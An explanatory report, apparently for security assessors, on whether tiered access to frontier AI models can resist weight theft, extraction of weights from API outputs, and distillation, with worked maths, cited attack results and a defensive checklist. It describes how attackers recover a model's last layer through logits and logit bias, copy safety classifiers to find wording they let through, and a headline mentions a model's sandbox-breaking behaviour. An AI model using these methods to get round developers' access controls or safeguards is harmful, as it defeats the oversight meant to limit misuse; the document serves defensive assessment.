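# Can access controls on AI models hold? Model extraction, reverse engineering and fast capability progress

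## What structured access is and how it can be bypassed

Structured access means that a developer keeps an AI model on its own computers and lets other people use it only through an interface the developer controls. This is usually an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program send requests over the internet and receive answers. During 2026, the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic have also used structured access to give some customers more abilities than others. The public gets a model with some abilities blocked, chiefly in cybersecurity and biology, while a smaller group of vetted customers gets the same model, or a more specialised one, with fewer blocks. This works as long as people outside the vetted group cannot get the blocked abilities another way.

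Structured access means that developers offer "controlled, arm's length interactions" with an AI system instead of handing out copies of it. The term comes from Toby Shevlane's AI governance paper *Structured access* (2022). In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a summary of the paper, Shevlane explained that laboratories at the time mostly either published a model for anyone to download or kept it to themselves. If they published it, they had no way of knowing what people did with it. If they kept it, outside researchers could not study it and nobody else benefited from it. He intended structured access as a workable middle option.

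Shevlane distinguishes two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use a model and for what. OpenAI's rules for GPT-3, its large language model, forbade targeted political advertising. Because every request passed through OpenAI's computers, the company could watch for violations and cut off customers who broke the rules. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from escaping the use controls by altering the model or making another version of it. Use controls do little without these, because a customer who has a copy of a model that refuses certain requests can retrain it until it stops refusing. This is why Shevlane prefers models that run in the cloud to software that runs on the user's own machine.

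Shevlane also considers how the controls could fail. An intruder might steal the model from the developer's server, or a user might reconstruct it by asking it enough questions. Computer scientists call the second method model stealing, and a quota on queries makes it harder. He mentions rival developers only in passing, granting that some systems are easy to reproduce and observing in an endnote that publicly displaying a capability shows others it is achievable. This brief treatment is reasonable for a scheme meant to police customers, but it leaves a large gap in one meant to keep a capability scarce, since a rival with its own data centre could develop the capability without becoming a customer.

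### Weights, tokens and logits

What an outsider can take from a language model depends on what its interface gives out. The model's weights are the numbers, many billions in a large model, that training has adjusted until the model performs well. They are stored in ordinary files, and anyone who has the files can run and change the model without the developer. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download.

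A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token it could write next, and then converts the logits into probabilities. If *z*ᵢ is the logit of token *i*, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

In an invented example, a model has only three candidates for the next word, though a real vocabulary has tens of thousands or more. After the words "the function returns a null", the model gives "pointer" a logit of 5, "value" 4 and "byte" 1, which the formula turns into probabilities of about 72%, 27% and 1%. A customer who receives the probabilities sees all three after a single request. One who receives only text sees one word per request, most often "pointer", and would have to repeat the request some 2,000 times to estimate the 27% with a standard error of one percentage point.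 The probabilities reveal the logits only up to a shared constant, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

### Degrees of access

Developers can open a model to different depths. The table runs from the most open arrangement to the most closed.

| Degree of access | What the user gets | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | The whole model, to run, study, retrain or pass on | A licence, and no practical way to recall the model |
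| Fine-tuning through an API | A version of the model with extra training on the user's own examples | The weights, a view of the training examples, and the power to withdraw the version |
| Logits or probabilities | The answer, plus scores for some or all of the alternatives at each token | The weights, and the choice of how many scores to show and how precisely |
| Text only | The answer | The weights, the scores and, if the developer wishes, the model's intermediate reasoning |
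| Vetted customers only | Any of the above except the weights, often with fewer refusals | Everything it keeps at that depth, plus the choice of who gets in |

The first four rows describe how much comes out of the model, while the last row, vetting, is about who receives it. A developer can therefore combine vetting with fine-tuning or plain text.

Security researchers use a coarser scale. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) calls access black-box when outside evaluators of a closed model can only send queries and observe outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as logits, and white-box access includes the weights and the training data.

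Shevlane welcomed OpenAI's decision to let GPT-3 users fine-tune the model and obtain its embeddings (the lists of numbers it uses to represent a piece of text), because researchers could learn more with this deeper access. He also asked how much of a model's inner workings a developer can expose before an attacker can steal the model. Anyone who designs an access scheme has to answer that question for each field the API returns.

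### The two-tier releases of 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, describes the two products as configurations of one model "sharing identical model weights". Fable is available to everyone and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of these safeguards for vetted individuals and organisations. Fable still allows some cybersecurity work, including searching source code for vulnerabilities, at every level of access. Anthropic also offers a narrower form of access to Mythos through Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and suggests repairs. Enterprise customers can therefore benefit from the model's findings without direct access to it.

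Anthropic has since replaced the pair with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 under the same arrangement. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the public version blocks penetration testing (trial attacks on a system), the writing of exploits (programs that use a flaw to break in) and most biology research tasks. Other Anthropic models answer the blocked requests, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology.

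OpenAI's scheme has more layers. In *Path to Astra* (2026), also published on 1 September, OpenAI announced that its model GPT-6 Astra had met the "Critical" threshold of its safety framework. This means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to give the advanced cybersecurity abilities first to a small group of testers, including, Fortune (2026) reported, the US government, and then to customers in Daybreak Blue. Blue is the lower of two tiers of vetted access that OpenAI had announced in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026); the higher is Daybreak Red.

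By the end of November, only part of that plan had come about. According to OpenAI's help page for Daybreak, Blue users get reduced refusals from GPT-6 Astra only within an organisation that also holds Red approval. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*), requires Red approval outright. Individuals can apply for Blue by passing an identity check and registering a physical security key, but only organisations can apply for Red. On 5 November, in *GPT‑6 Cyber*, OpenAI also introduced a separate model trained specifically to find and validate exploitable vulnerabilities. Even Red customers need further approval to use it, and their requests must come from internet addresses on an approved list.

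Fable and Mythos share one set of weights, so a thief who takes Fable's weights also has Mythos, and a user who gets past Fable's refusals reaches abilities that Anthropic meant for vetted customers. When the restricted model is trained separately, a user who gets past the public model's refusals gets only what the public model can do. In OpenAI's case that is still a lot, because the company placed Astra itself at the Critical level.

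Both companies can change these limits after release. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that the US government restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. It lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 after Anthropic added classifiers, programs that spot and block risky requests, and Mythos 5 later returned to a smaller group of users than before. Nobody could have restricted access this way if the models' weights had already been on thousands of private computers. Shevlane argued that a developer who learns of serious harm should still be able to withdraw or narrow access.

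### Three ways round the controls

An outsider who wants the restricted ability can obtain the model itself, copy its behaviour from its answers, or build the ability independently. Hurel and colleagues also list stealing a model and reconstructing its capabilities as separate risks. A defence against one route may do nothing against another. The judgements below about who can attempt each route are based on what it requires.

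Recovering the model means obtaining some or all of the developer's own weights. The direct method is to steal the files, by breaking into the developer's network or recruiting someone who works there. A state intelligence service is the most likely to succeed. A criminal group might succeed if it happened to find a willing insider, and a rival laboratory could make excellent use of the files but would risk prosecution and its business. The indirect method is to calculate weights from the numbers an API returns. This requires mathematical skill and many queries but no break-in, so a few capable researchers with ordinary accounts can try it, whoever employs them. How much they can recover depends heavily on whether the API returns logits.

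Someone can copy a model's behaviour without taking its weights. They send many prompts to the provider's model, then train another model on the answers so that it responds similarly. This is called distillation, or adversarial distillation when the provider has not given permission. The provider's model is the teacher and the new model is the student. The student has its own weights and can be much smaller than the teacher. It also may not inherit the teacher's safeguards, which Help Net Security gives as one reason for Anthropic's concern about the practice.

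*Model Extraction*, a short guide from the American research institute RAND, rates the difficulty of such copying as low to moderate where a provider has no access controls or query limits, and the consequence as high. (RAND uses "model extraction" only for behavioural copying. Here the term also covers calculating a model's weights from its answers.) Rojas gives the price of GPT-6.2 Astra as $40 per million output tokens, so 100,000 answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $8,000. A hobbyist could pay that and train a small open-weight model on the answers. A criminal group could do the same through stolen accounts. A rival laboratory, or a state working through one, already has a strong model to use as the student and the computers to train it on far more answers. How capable the copy would be is much less certain than the price, because a student model can pick up its teacher's style without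 its skill.

In independent replication, another developer trains its own model to the same ability without any contact with the restricted one, so refusals, quotas and identity checks do not stop this. Training at the frontier costs so much that only rival laboratories, and states that own or fund them, can attempt it. Criminals and hobbyists have to wait, but if one of those laboratories publishes its weights or a thief leaks stolen ones, everyone else can have the ability that same day.

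Misuse by an admitted user is a different problem from copying. A customer who tricks the public model into writing an exploit, or an employee of a vetted organisation who uses the full version to attack a competitor, is still using the developer's copy, so the developer can log the requests, improve its classifiers and close the account. OpenAI reports progress against such misuse. In the company's own set of cyber jailbreak tests (attempts to talk a model out of its refusals), Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. These tests don't measure resistance to copying, because a copier can collect thousands of answers to ordinary programming questions that there is no reason to refuse. The two problems overlap when a vetted customer resells access, which OpenAI forbids, because the buyer may be a copier seeking the answers that the public version withholds.

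### An invented case

In an invented example, a provider has trained a model that is unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities. It gives 50 vetted organisations access to the full model and offers the public a version that refuses to look for vulnerabilities. Both versions run on the same weights and return only text. The provider withholds the intermediate steps the model writes before it answers, known as protected reasoning. If each organisation gives access to 20 of its staff, 1,000 people can query the full version.

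The two tiers make no difference to a thief, because there is only one set of weights to steal, but they matter a great deal to someone copying the model from its answers. The public version gives a copier good programming answers but few examples of the restricted skill, while a single account among the 1,000 gives those examples in whatever quantity the provider allows before it notices. A rival laboratory training its own model needs neither version. If the rival develops the same ability eight months after the provider and sells it to anyone who asks, the restriction has provided eight months of lead time, even if no one stole or copied anything.

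## Checking whether the model itself can be recovered

Every answer from a hosted model carries some information about its weights, the numbers inside it. If the model is simple and its answers are precise, a customer can treat the answers as equations and solve for the weights, sometimes with a few dozen queries. Nobody has publicly done this for a whole large language model, but researchers have recovered a single layer for as little as $4, and the providers changed their APIs afterwards. Someone who steals the weight files gets the whole model, so an assessor has to examine both the API and where the developer stores the weights.

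### Three answers, three unknowns

The simplest case is logistic regression, a common model that turns a list of *d* input numbers into a probability. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant β, and squeezes the total into the range between 0 and 1:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*_d*x*_d + β)))

Anyone who sees the exact probability can undo the squeezing:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*_d*x*_d + β

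Each answer gives a linear equation in the model's *d* + 1 unknowns. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues pointed out in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) that *d* + 1 answers are therefore enough to determine the model, as long as no query repeats what the others already imply.

In an invented example, a filter uses two inputs to estimate the probability that a request is a hacking attempt. Its secret numbers are *w*₁ = 2, *w*₂ = −1 and β = −0.5. A customer sends three queries.

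| Inputs (*x*₁, *x*₂) | Probability returned | ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) | What the customer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | β = −0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.8176 | 1.5 | *w*₁ + β = 1.5, so *w*₁ = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.1824 | −1.5 | *w*₂ + β = −1.5, so *w*₂ = −1 |

Rounding hardly helps the owner. If the filter showed only 38%, 82% and 18%, the customer would calculate 2.01, −1.03 and −0.49, which are close enough to predict almost all of the filter's decisions.

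Tramèr and colleagues tried this on a range of two-class data sets. The attack needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. At Google's prices it would have cost less than ten cents. They also attacked models they had trained in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML, two services that hosted customers' models. Copying a handwritten-digit classifier at Amazon took 650 queries and 70 seconds. The number of queries depends on the number of unknowns, so training a model on a large private data set does not make it harder to copy.

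A small neural network with 2,225 unknowns was harder to copy because its equations can't be solved directly. Even so, 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed with it more than 99.9% of the time. When an API returned only the predicted class, the attacks still produced copies that matched the original on over 99% of inputs for several types of model, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries.

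This matters to providers of large language models because they also run smaller models, such as the classifiers that block risky requests. If customers can see a classifier's scores, an attacker may be able to copy the classifier and then search offline for wording that it lets through. Tramèr and colleagues gave the same warning about spam filters and malware detectors.

### Matching the task and matching the model

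*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two measures of how good a copy is. Accuracy is how often the copy gives the right answer, and fidelity is how often it gives the same answer as the original, including when the original is wrong.

Suppose the invented provider's model regularly overlooks one kind of memory error. A rival who wants to find vulnerabilities would prefer a copy that catches the error, but an attacker who wants to rehearse against the provider's model would prefer a copy that overlooks it too. RAND warns that a stolen model can serve as a safe "training range" for finding weaknesses in the original. A provider trying to keep an ability scarce has more to fear from an accurate copy than from an exact one, because the ability is useful whether or not the copy reproduces the original's quirks.

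Perfect fidelity, where the two models agree on every possible input, is the most that queries can achieve. Recovering the exact weights is impossible for many networks, because different weights can produce identical behaviour. The standard example uses ReLU networks, whose artificial neurons pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative numbers with zero. Consider a one-neuron network:

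*f*(*x*) = 1 + 3 · max(0, 2*x* − 4)

The function 1 + 3 · max(0, 2*x* − 4) returns 1 until *x* reaches 2 and then rises with a slope of 6. The function 1 + 6 · max(0, *x* − 2) gives the same output for every *x*. No query can therefore show whether the owner's weights are 3 and 2 or 6 and 1, but either pair works equally well for a thief.

Jagielski and colleagues also proved that some networks take an impractical number of queries to copy perfectly. Such a network can return zero almost everywhere and behave differently only in a tiny region of its input space, which a customer can find only by luck. For a network 30 neurons wide, with inputs that take 256 possible values each, their construction requires on the order of 256¹⁰ queries, or about 10²⁴. This rules out an efficient attack that works on every network, but we can infer much less from it about the networks people actually train,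 because those aren't designed to hide their behavior from customers.

### Small networks recovered exactly

ReLU networks are unusually exposed to extraction because their outputs consist of flat pieces joined at creases. Each crease marks the inputs at which one neuron switches on or off. An attacker can locate the creases by changing an input in tiny steps and watching for a change of slope. The direction of a crease gives that neuron's weights, up to the scaling described above. Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can account for its effect and repeat the search one layer deeper.

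*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) used this approach to recover a network of 100,000 parameters with about three million queries, in less than an hour. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) then introduced a method whose running time grows polynomially, meaning roughly as a fixed power of the network's size instead of multiplying with every added neuron. The paper demonstrated the method on an image classifier with eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million parameters.

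These attacks rely on precise numerical outputs. Others work when the API returns only a label, such as "cat". *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reported recovering networks of up to 100,000 parameters from labels alone, within several hours on a single processor core. Researchers later claimed a polynomial-time attack for deep networks in this setting, but *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) questioned the claim.

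*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) reports a complete label-only attack on image classifiers with four and six hidden layers, each only 16 neurons wide. The attack recovered every neuron except those that never or almost never switch on, and the copies gave the same output as the originals on over 98% of 100,000 random inputs. Most earlier attacks assumed that the attacker knows the network's layout in advance. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) considers attackers who do not.

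These methods do not carry over to large language models. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) list the obstacles in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. A language model takes separate tokens as input, so an attacker cannot change the input in tiny steps. Its neurons often use smooth functions that leave no creases. The methods cannot handle some of its components, such as attention, which lets the model draw on earlier words, and its API returns numbers of limited precision. Language models are also far bigger, and one with 70 billion parameters is nearly 60,000 times the size of the network that Canales-Martínez and colleagues recovered.

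### The last layer of a language model

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues therefore started from the other end. Before a language model writes a token, it condenses what it has read into a list of numbers, the hidden vector. It then multiplies this vector by a matrix to get one logit for every token in the vocabulary:

**z** = **W** · **g**

Here **g** is the hidden vector, with *h* entries, and **z** is the list of logits, with *l* entries. The matrix **W** is tall and thin because *l* is much larger than *h*. A vocabulary may hold 100,000 tokens, while the hidden vector has only a few thousand entries. The logits can therefore vary in only *h* independent ways, however many prompts someone tries.

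In an invented example, a model has four tokens and a hidden vector of two numbers. Its secret matrix has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). Three prompts happen to produce the hidden vectors (1, 2), (3, 1) and (2, −1). A customer with access to the logits sees only this:

| Token | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pointer" | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| "value" | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| "byte" | 3 | 4 | 1 |
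| "string" | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Column C equals column B minus column A. The logits for any further prompt would also be some mixture of A and B. The rank of the table is the smallest number of columns whose mixtures can reproduce all the others. Here it is 2, so the customer has learned that the hidden vector has two entries without seeing the vector itself.

Real logits contain rounding errors, which obscure this result. Researchers therefore use singular value decomposition, a standard calculation that measures how much a table varies in each independent direction. The variation falls sharply after the *h*-th direction. In tests on six open-weight models, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues found the width to within one dimension for five of them. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of 768, but they showed that the model uses only 757 dimensions.

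The same calculation yields the matrix itself, but only in the form **W** · **G**, where **G** is an unknown *h*-by-*h* matrix. Some ambiguity of this kind is unavoidable, because rotating every hidden vector and rotating **W** to compensate leaves all the logits unchanged.

No commercial API returned complete logits, but OpenAI's API returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens. It also let customers set a logit bias, an adjustment that makes chosen tokens more or less likely. Developers use it, for example, to stop a model from using certain words. The researchers could work out the complete logits by using the bias to raise unlikely tokens into the top five, a few at a time.

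With OpenAI's permission, they tried this on five of its models.

| OpenAI model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

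OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. The researchers recovered the full last layer only for ada and babbage and then deleted the data. They estimated the other costs without carrying out the attack, to protect the weights.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently found the same leak. They collected nearly 6,000 lists of outputs from another version of gpt-3.5-turbo and saw the sharp fall between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and corrupted answers push the figure up. They put the cost at under $1,000. They inferred from the width that the model used about 7 billion parameters for each token, a commercial detail that a rival might pay for.

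The attack recovered one layer of each model and did not produce a working copy. The last layer takes a hidden vector as input, and an attacker without the earlier layers cannot compute that vector from a prompt. The last layer also holds only a small share of a model's weights. In the open-weight model Llama 3 70B, which has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and a hidden width of 8,192, it holds about 1.05 billion of the 70 billion weights, or 1.5%. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences and no obvious way to recover a second layer. They thought the result mattered because it was the first to extract precise information about the weights of a deployed model of this type.

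OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs in response, to block the attack or make it more expensive. Hiding the probabilities is not enough, because Carlini and colleagues could still work out the logits, at a higher price, by adjusting the bias setting until the model's chosen token changed. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover complete outputs once a provider removed the bias setting, but they objected to removing it because customers have good uses for it. Carlini and colleagues suggested replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens.

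### What researchers have added since

In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) later tested how much further the last-layer attack can go. Most language models scale the hidden vector to a fixed length before the final multiplication, which places their logits on a high-dimensional ellipse. Anyone who can determine the ellipse's shape reduces the number of values still missing from **W** from *h*² to roughly *h*²/2. They calculated that the necessary queries would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo, and more than $16 million for a 70-billion-parameter model priced like GPT-4 Turbo. By a rough extrapolation, the calculation would then take thousands of years on their 64 processors. They also noted that OpenAI was by then the only major commercial provider still offering log-probabilities, and only for a handful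 of models.

Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) showed in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* that the order in which a model ranks tokens, without any probabilities, is enough to reveal the model's width and an approximate last layer. They tested this on Pythia 70M, a very small open-weight model. A customer who can forbid tokens can obtain the order by forbidding the top token, seeing what replaces it, and continuing down the vocabulary. The simple list of forbidden tokens that Carlini and colleagues recommended as a defence can therefore still leak this order.

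The leak is slow because a customer needs about one query per token in the vocabulary to get each complete ranking. Pythia 70M has a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, and one of the reconstructions in the paper used 65,536 rankings, or about 3.3 billion queries for a model that is tiny by today's standards. Finlayson and colleagues found that the attack fails if customers see no more top-ranked tokens than the model's hidden width. Limiting customers to a short list of forbidden tokens should have the same effect.

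Another defence adds small disturbances to the logits. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) adapts a technique for marking machine-written text so that an outsider would calculate the wrong rank. It is hard to disturb the logits enough without making the answers worse. Khilar (2026) tested plain random noise on a toy model of width 64 in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*. As the noise grew, the recovered matrix became less accurate, but the correct width remained visible even when the noise was as large as the logits, so a provider that adds simple noise may protect its layer but still reveal its width.

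Khilar also studied the layer beneath the last one. In the toy model, 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one matrix could change without affecting any output, so no number of queries could reveal them. Khilar concludes that the attack stops at one layer because the outputs lack the information, so a better technique would not help. The evidence comes from one small artificial model. The result is also less reassuring than it seems, because a thief would not need weights that never affect an output.

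Two theoretical papers, *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) and *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), are less reassuring. They extend the rank argument from single tokens to whole sequences. If a model's logits follow a compact enough pattern across many sequences, someone who can request logits for any text can build a copy that closely imitates the behaviour of the entire model without having the same weights, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially. Learning from ordinary text samples alone is much harder in the worst case, and researchers widely believe it is infeasible even for some very simple models.

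Nobody has turned these proofs into an attack on a commercial model, and a polynomial number of queries can still be far too many to pay for. They do give a provider a reason to keep logits private that has nothing to do with the last layer. (Worst-case results say little about how well a student model learns from a teacher's text in practice.)

### Stolen and leaked weights

Someone who steals the weight files doesn't need these mathematical methods. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. Attackers can run unauthorised code on the developer's machines, use stolen credentials, undermine the system that controls access, or bypass the main defences. They can also exploit weaknesses specific to AI systems, gain some access to the developer's data or networks, enter the building, tamper with a supplier's products,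 or bribe, threaten or infiltrate the staff. Extraction through an API is one of the AI-specific attacks, so securing the API addresses very little of the list.

The report also defines five security levels, each according to the attacker that a system at that level could probably stop.

| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attacker's effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One capable person for several days, with up to $1,000 |
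| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person for several weeks, with up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | About ten experienced people for several months, with up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | About 100 people for a year, with up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | About 1,000 people for several years, with up to $1 billion |

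Nevo and colleagues judged in 2024 that no developer could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would require new research and help from national security agencies. For the nearer term, they advised developers to keep fewer copies of the weights, give fewer people access to them, and harden the software staff use to work with them.

The best-known leak of model weights came from an authorized release, not a break-in. In February 2023, Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the internet forum 4chan. Meta had vetted the applicants, but each received a complete copy, so a single recipient could leak the models. Structured access avoids this failure because the provider never hands over the files. The risk returns if a provider installs its model on a customer's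 own servers without strong protection.

Hardware can also leak information about a model. A chip's power consumption changes slightly with the numbers it processes. Jagielski and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers measured the power drawn by a small processor and recovered a network that behaved identically to the original. *A Review of Confidentiality Threats Against Embedded Neural Network Models* (2021) finds that most attacks of this kind on networks built into devices aim to extract the model. In work that Carlini and colleagues cite, an attacker whose program ran on the same server as a language model could determine the size of every hidden layer. These attacks require someone to hold the device or share the server, which an ordinary API customer cannot do.

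Model weights are enormous files, so developers can make them harder to steal by limiting how fast data leaves their systems. When Anthropic activated stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described such limits, along with a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. The company designed that standard mainly against attackers without state backing, and its policy at the time excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic. The standard corresponds roughly to RAND's level 3.

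The invented provider could slow the theft of its weights by limiting its connection speed. If the weights occupy one terabyte, a thief could copy them in a little over two hours at one gigabit per second. At ten megabits per second, the transfer would take more than nine days, which gives the security team time to detect it. The slower connection still carries about 300,000 tokens of plain text per second, so customers might never notice the limit. The limit would not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a hard drive.

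### What an assessor should check

An assessor can begin with the API and finish with the building. The invented provider serves as the example throughout.

1. List every field the API returns and every setting a customer can change, including those in old versions that still work. Log-probabilities, rankings, logit bias and lists of forbidden tokens all matter. The invented provider returns only text. If it also offers no bias setting and no list of forbidden tokens, none of the published last-layer attacks applies.

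2. Before adding a field, calculate what it would give away. Suppose the provider wants to add a logit bias and the top five log-probabilities to a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 and a width of 8,192. By the plain version of the published method, the last layer would take about 205 million queries and the width alone about 17 million. With a limit of 10,000 queries per person per day, five people working together would need eleven years for the layer and eleven months for the width. All 1,000 authorised users together would need three weeks and two days respectively.

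3. Run the attack. The provider knows the true width, so its staff can collect outputs from an ordinary customer account and see whether the calculation finds it. They should repeat the test whenever the API changes.

4. Look for small models that return scores. The invented provider's public version refuses to search for vulnerabilities, and if a simple classifier makes that decision, customers should not see its confidence values.

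5. Count the copies of the weights and the people who can read them, including backups, cloud regions and contractors. Both versions of the invented model share one set of weights, so the servers for the public version need the same protection as those for the 50 vetted organisations.

6. Name the attacker the scheme is supposed to stop, and compare that attacker with the security level of the least protected copy. Level 3 may be adequate if the provider wants to keep its model from criminals. If it wants to deny the ability to a hostile intelligence service, it needs at least level 4, and careful vetting of customers will not make up for a lower one.

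7. Ask whether anyone outside the company runs the model on hardware they control, or runs their own programs on the machines that serve it. If so, the assessor should treat power measurements, shared servers and physical theft as realistic risks and bring in a hardware specialist.

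## Estimating how much capability can be copied from answers

How much a student model gains from training on a provider's answers depends on how well those answers cover the skill, how capable the student already was, and how much further training it gets. Experiments in 2023 suggested that students picked up the style of the provider's model but little of its ability. Copying worked much better in later experiments, which used stronger students and answers that showed the reasoning.

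### From answers to a student model

The copier collects prompts that exercise the skill, sends them to the teacher and stores the replies. If a program can check the replies, for instance by running the code in them, the copier throws out the failures. The copier then trains the student on the remaining replies by supervised fine-tuning. For each token of each reply, the student predicts the token from the prompt and the preceding part of the reply, and the training software adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's actual token more likely.

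Many developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts problems with checkable answers and the software strengthens whatever produced the successful attempts. A teacher can help at this stage too. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, describes copiers who ask a strong model to grade answers and explain its criteria, then train the student on the explanations.

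Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are both part of post-training. They refine a model that has already learned language and facts from an enormous body of text during pre-training. The American think tank CNAS (2026) notes that copied outputs can be used in either phase, but the experiments below all concern post-training.

### Learning from probabilities and learning from text

Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) distinguishes two ways a student model can learn from a teacher model. The student can match the teacher's next-token probabilities, which requires access to them, or train on the teacher's text, which any customer can collect.

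With probabilities, the software first softens both models' predictions by dividing the logits by a number τ, the temperature:

*p*ᵢ(τ) = exp(*z*ᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / τ)

A temperature above 1 makes the unlikely tokens more prominent, so the student learns more about how the teacher ranks them. If *q*ᵢ(τ) is the student's softened probability for the same token, the loss (the number that training tries to reduce) is

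*L*_soft = τ² · Σᵢ *p*ᵢ(τ) · ln(*p*ᵢ(τ) / *q*ᵢ(τ))

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. The factor τ² keeps the size of the adjustments roughly steady when the temperature changes.

With text alone, the student uses the ordinary next-token loss, the same one that developers use in pre-training:

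*L*_text = −Σₜ ln *q*(*y*ₜ | prompt, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

Here *y*ₜ is the token the teacher wrote at position *t*. The loss is small if the student gave that token a high probability.

To illustrate the difference, suppose an untrained student spreads its guesses more evenly than the invented model from earlier, which had three candidates to follow "the function returns a null".

| Token | Teacher, τ = 1 | Teacher, τ = 2 | Student, τ = 1 |
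|---|---|---|---|
| "pointer" | 72% | 57% | 40% |
| "value" | 27% | 35% | 40% |
| "byte" | 1% | 8% | 20% |

If the copier sees the teacher's probabilities, one request corrects all three of the student's guesses, and the loss at temperature 1 is 0.28. If the copier sees only the word "pointer", the loss is −ln 0.40, or 0.92. Training then raises the student's probability for "pointer" but doesn't show it that "value" was a reasonable choice and "byte" a poor one. The teacher would write "byte" about once in 76 attempts, so a copier might never see it.

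Averaged over many samples, the text loss equals the divergence at temperature 1 plus a constant that the student can't change, so both losses are lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Text gives the copier less information per answer than the probabilities would. Collecting more answers can make up for some of that loss, but it can't recover protected reasoning.

Probabilities also allow a method that Hugging Face calls on-policy distillation. The student model generates its own answer and the teacher model scores every token, which helps correct the student's own mistakes. According to Hugging Face, developers of the Qwen3 models reported that this took about a tenth of the computing time of reinforcement learning and gave better results. A customer who receives only text can't do it this way, so providers have another reason to withhold log-probabilities, besides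 protecting the last layer.

### Style without much ability

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained models with between 1.5 and 13 billion parameters to imitate ChatGPT. Their general training set contained up to 150 million tokens, mostly from conversations that users had posted online. They did not need OpenAI's API to collect it, so a quota on API use could not have stopped them.

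The results looked excellent at first. About 70 crowd workers compared answers without knowing which model wrote them, and rated roughly 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The student had learned ChatGPT's style. It used a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did before training, and in 81% afterwards. When ChatGPT answered the same questions a second time, it used a list in 83% of the cases where it had used one the first time.

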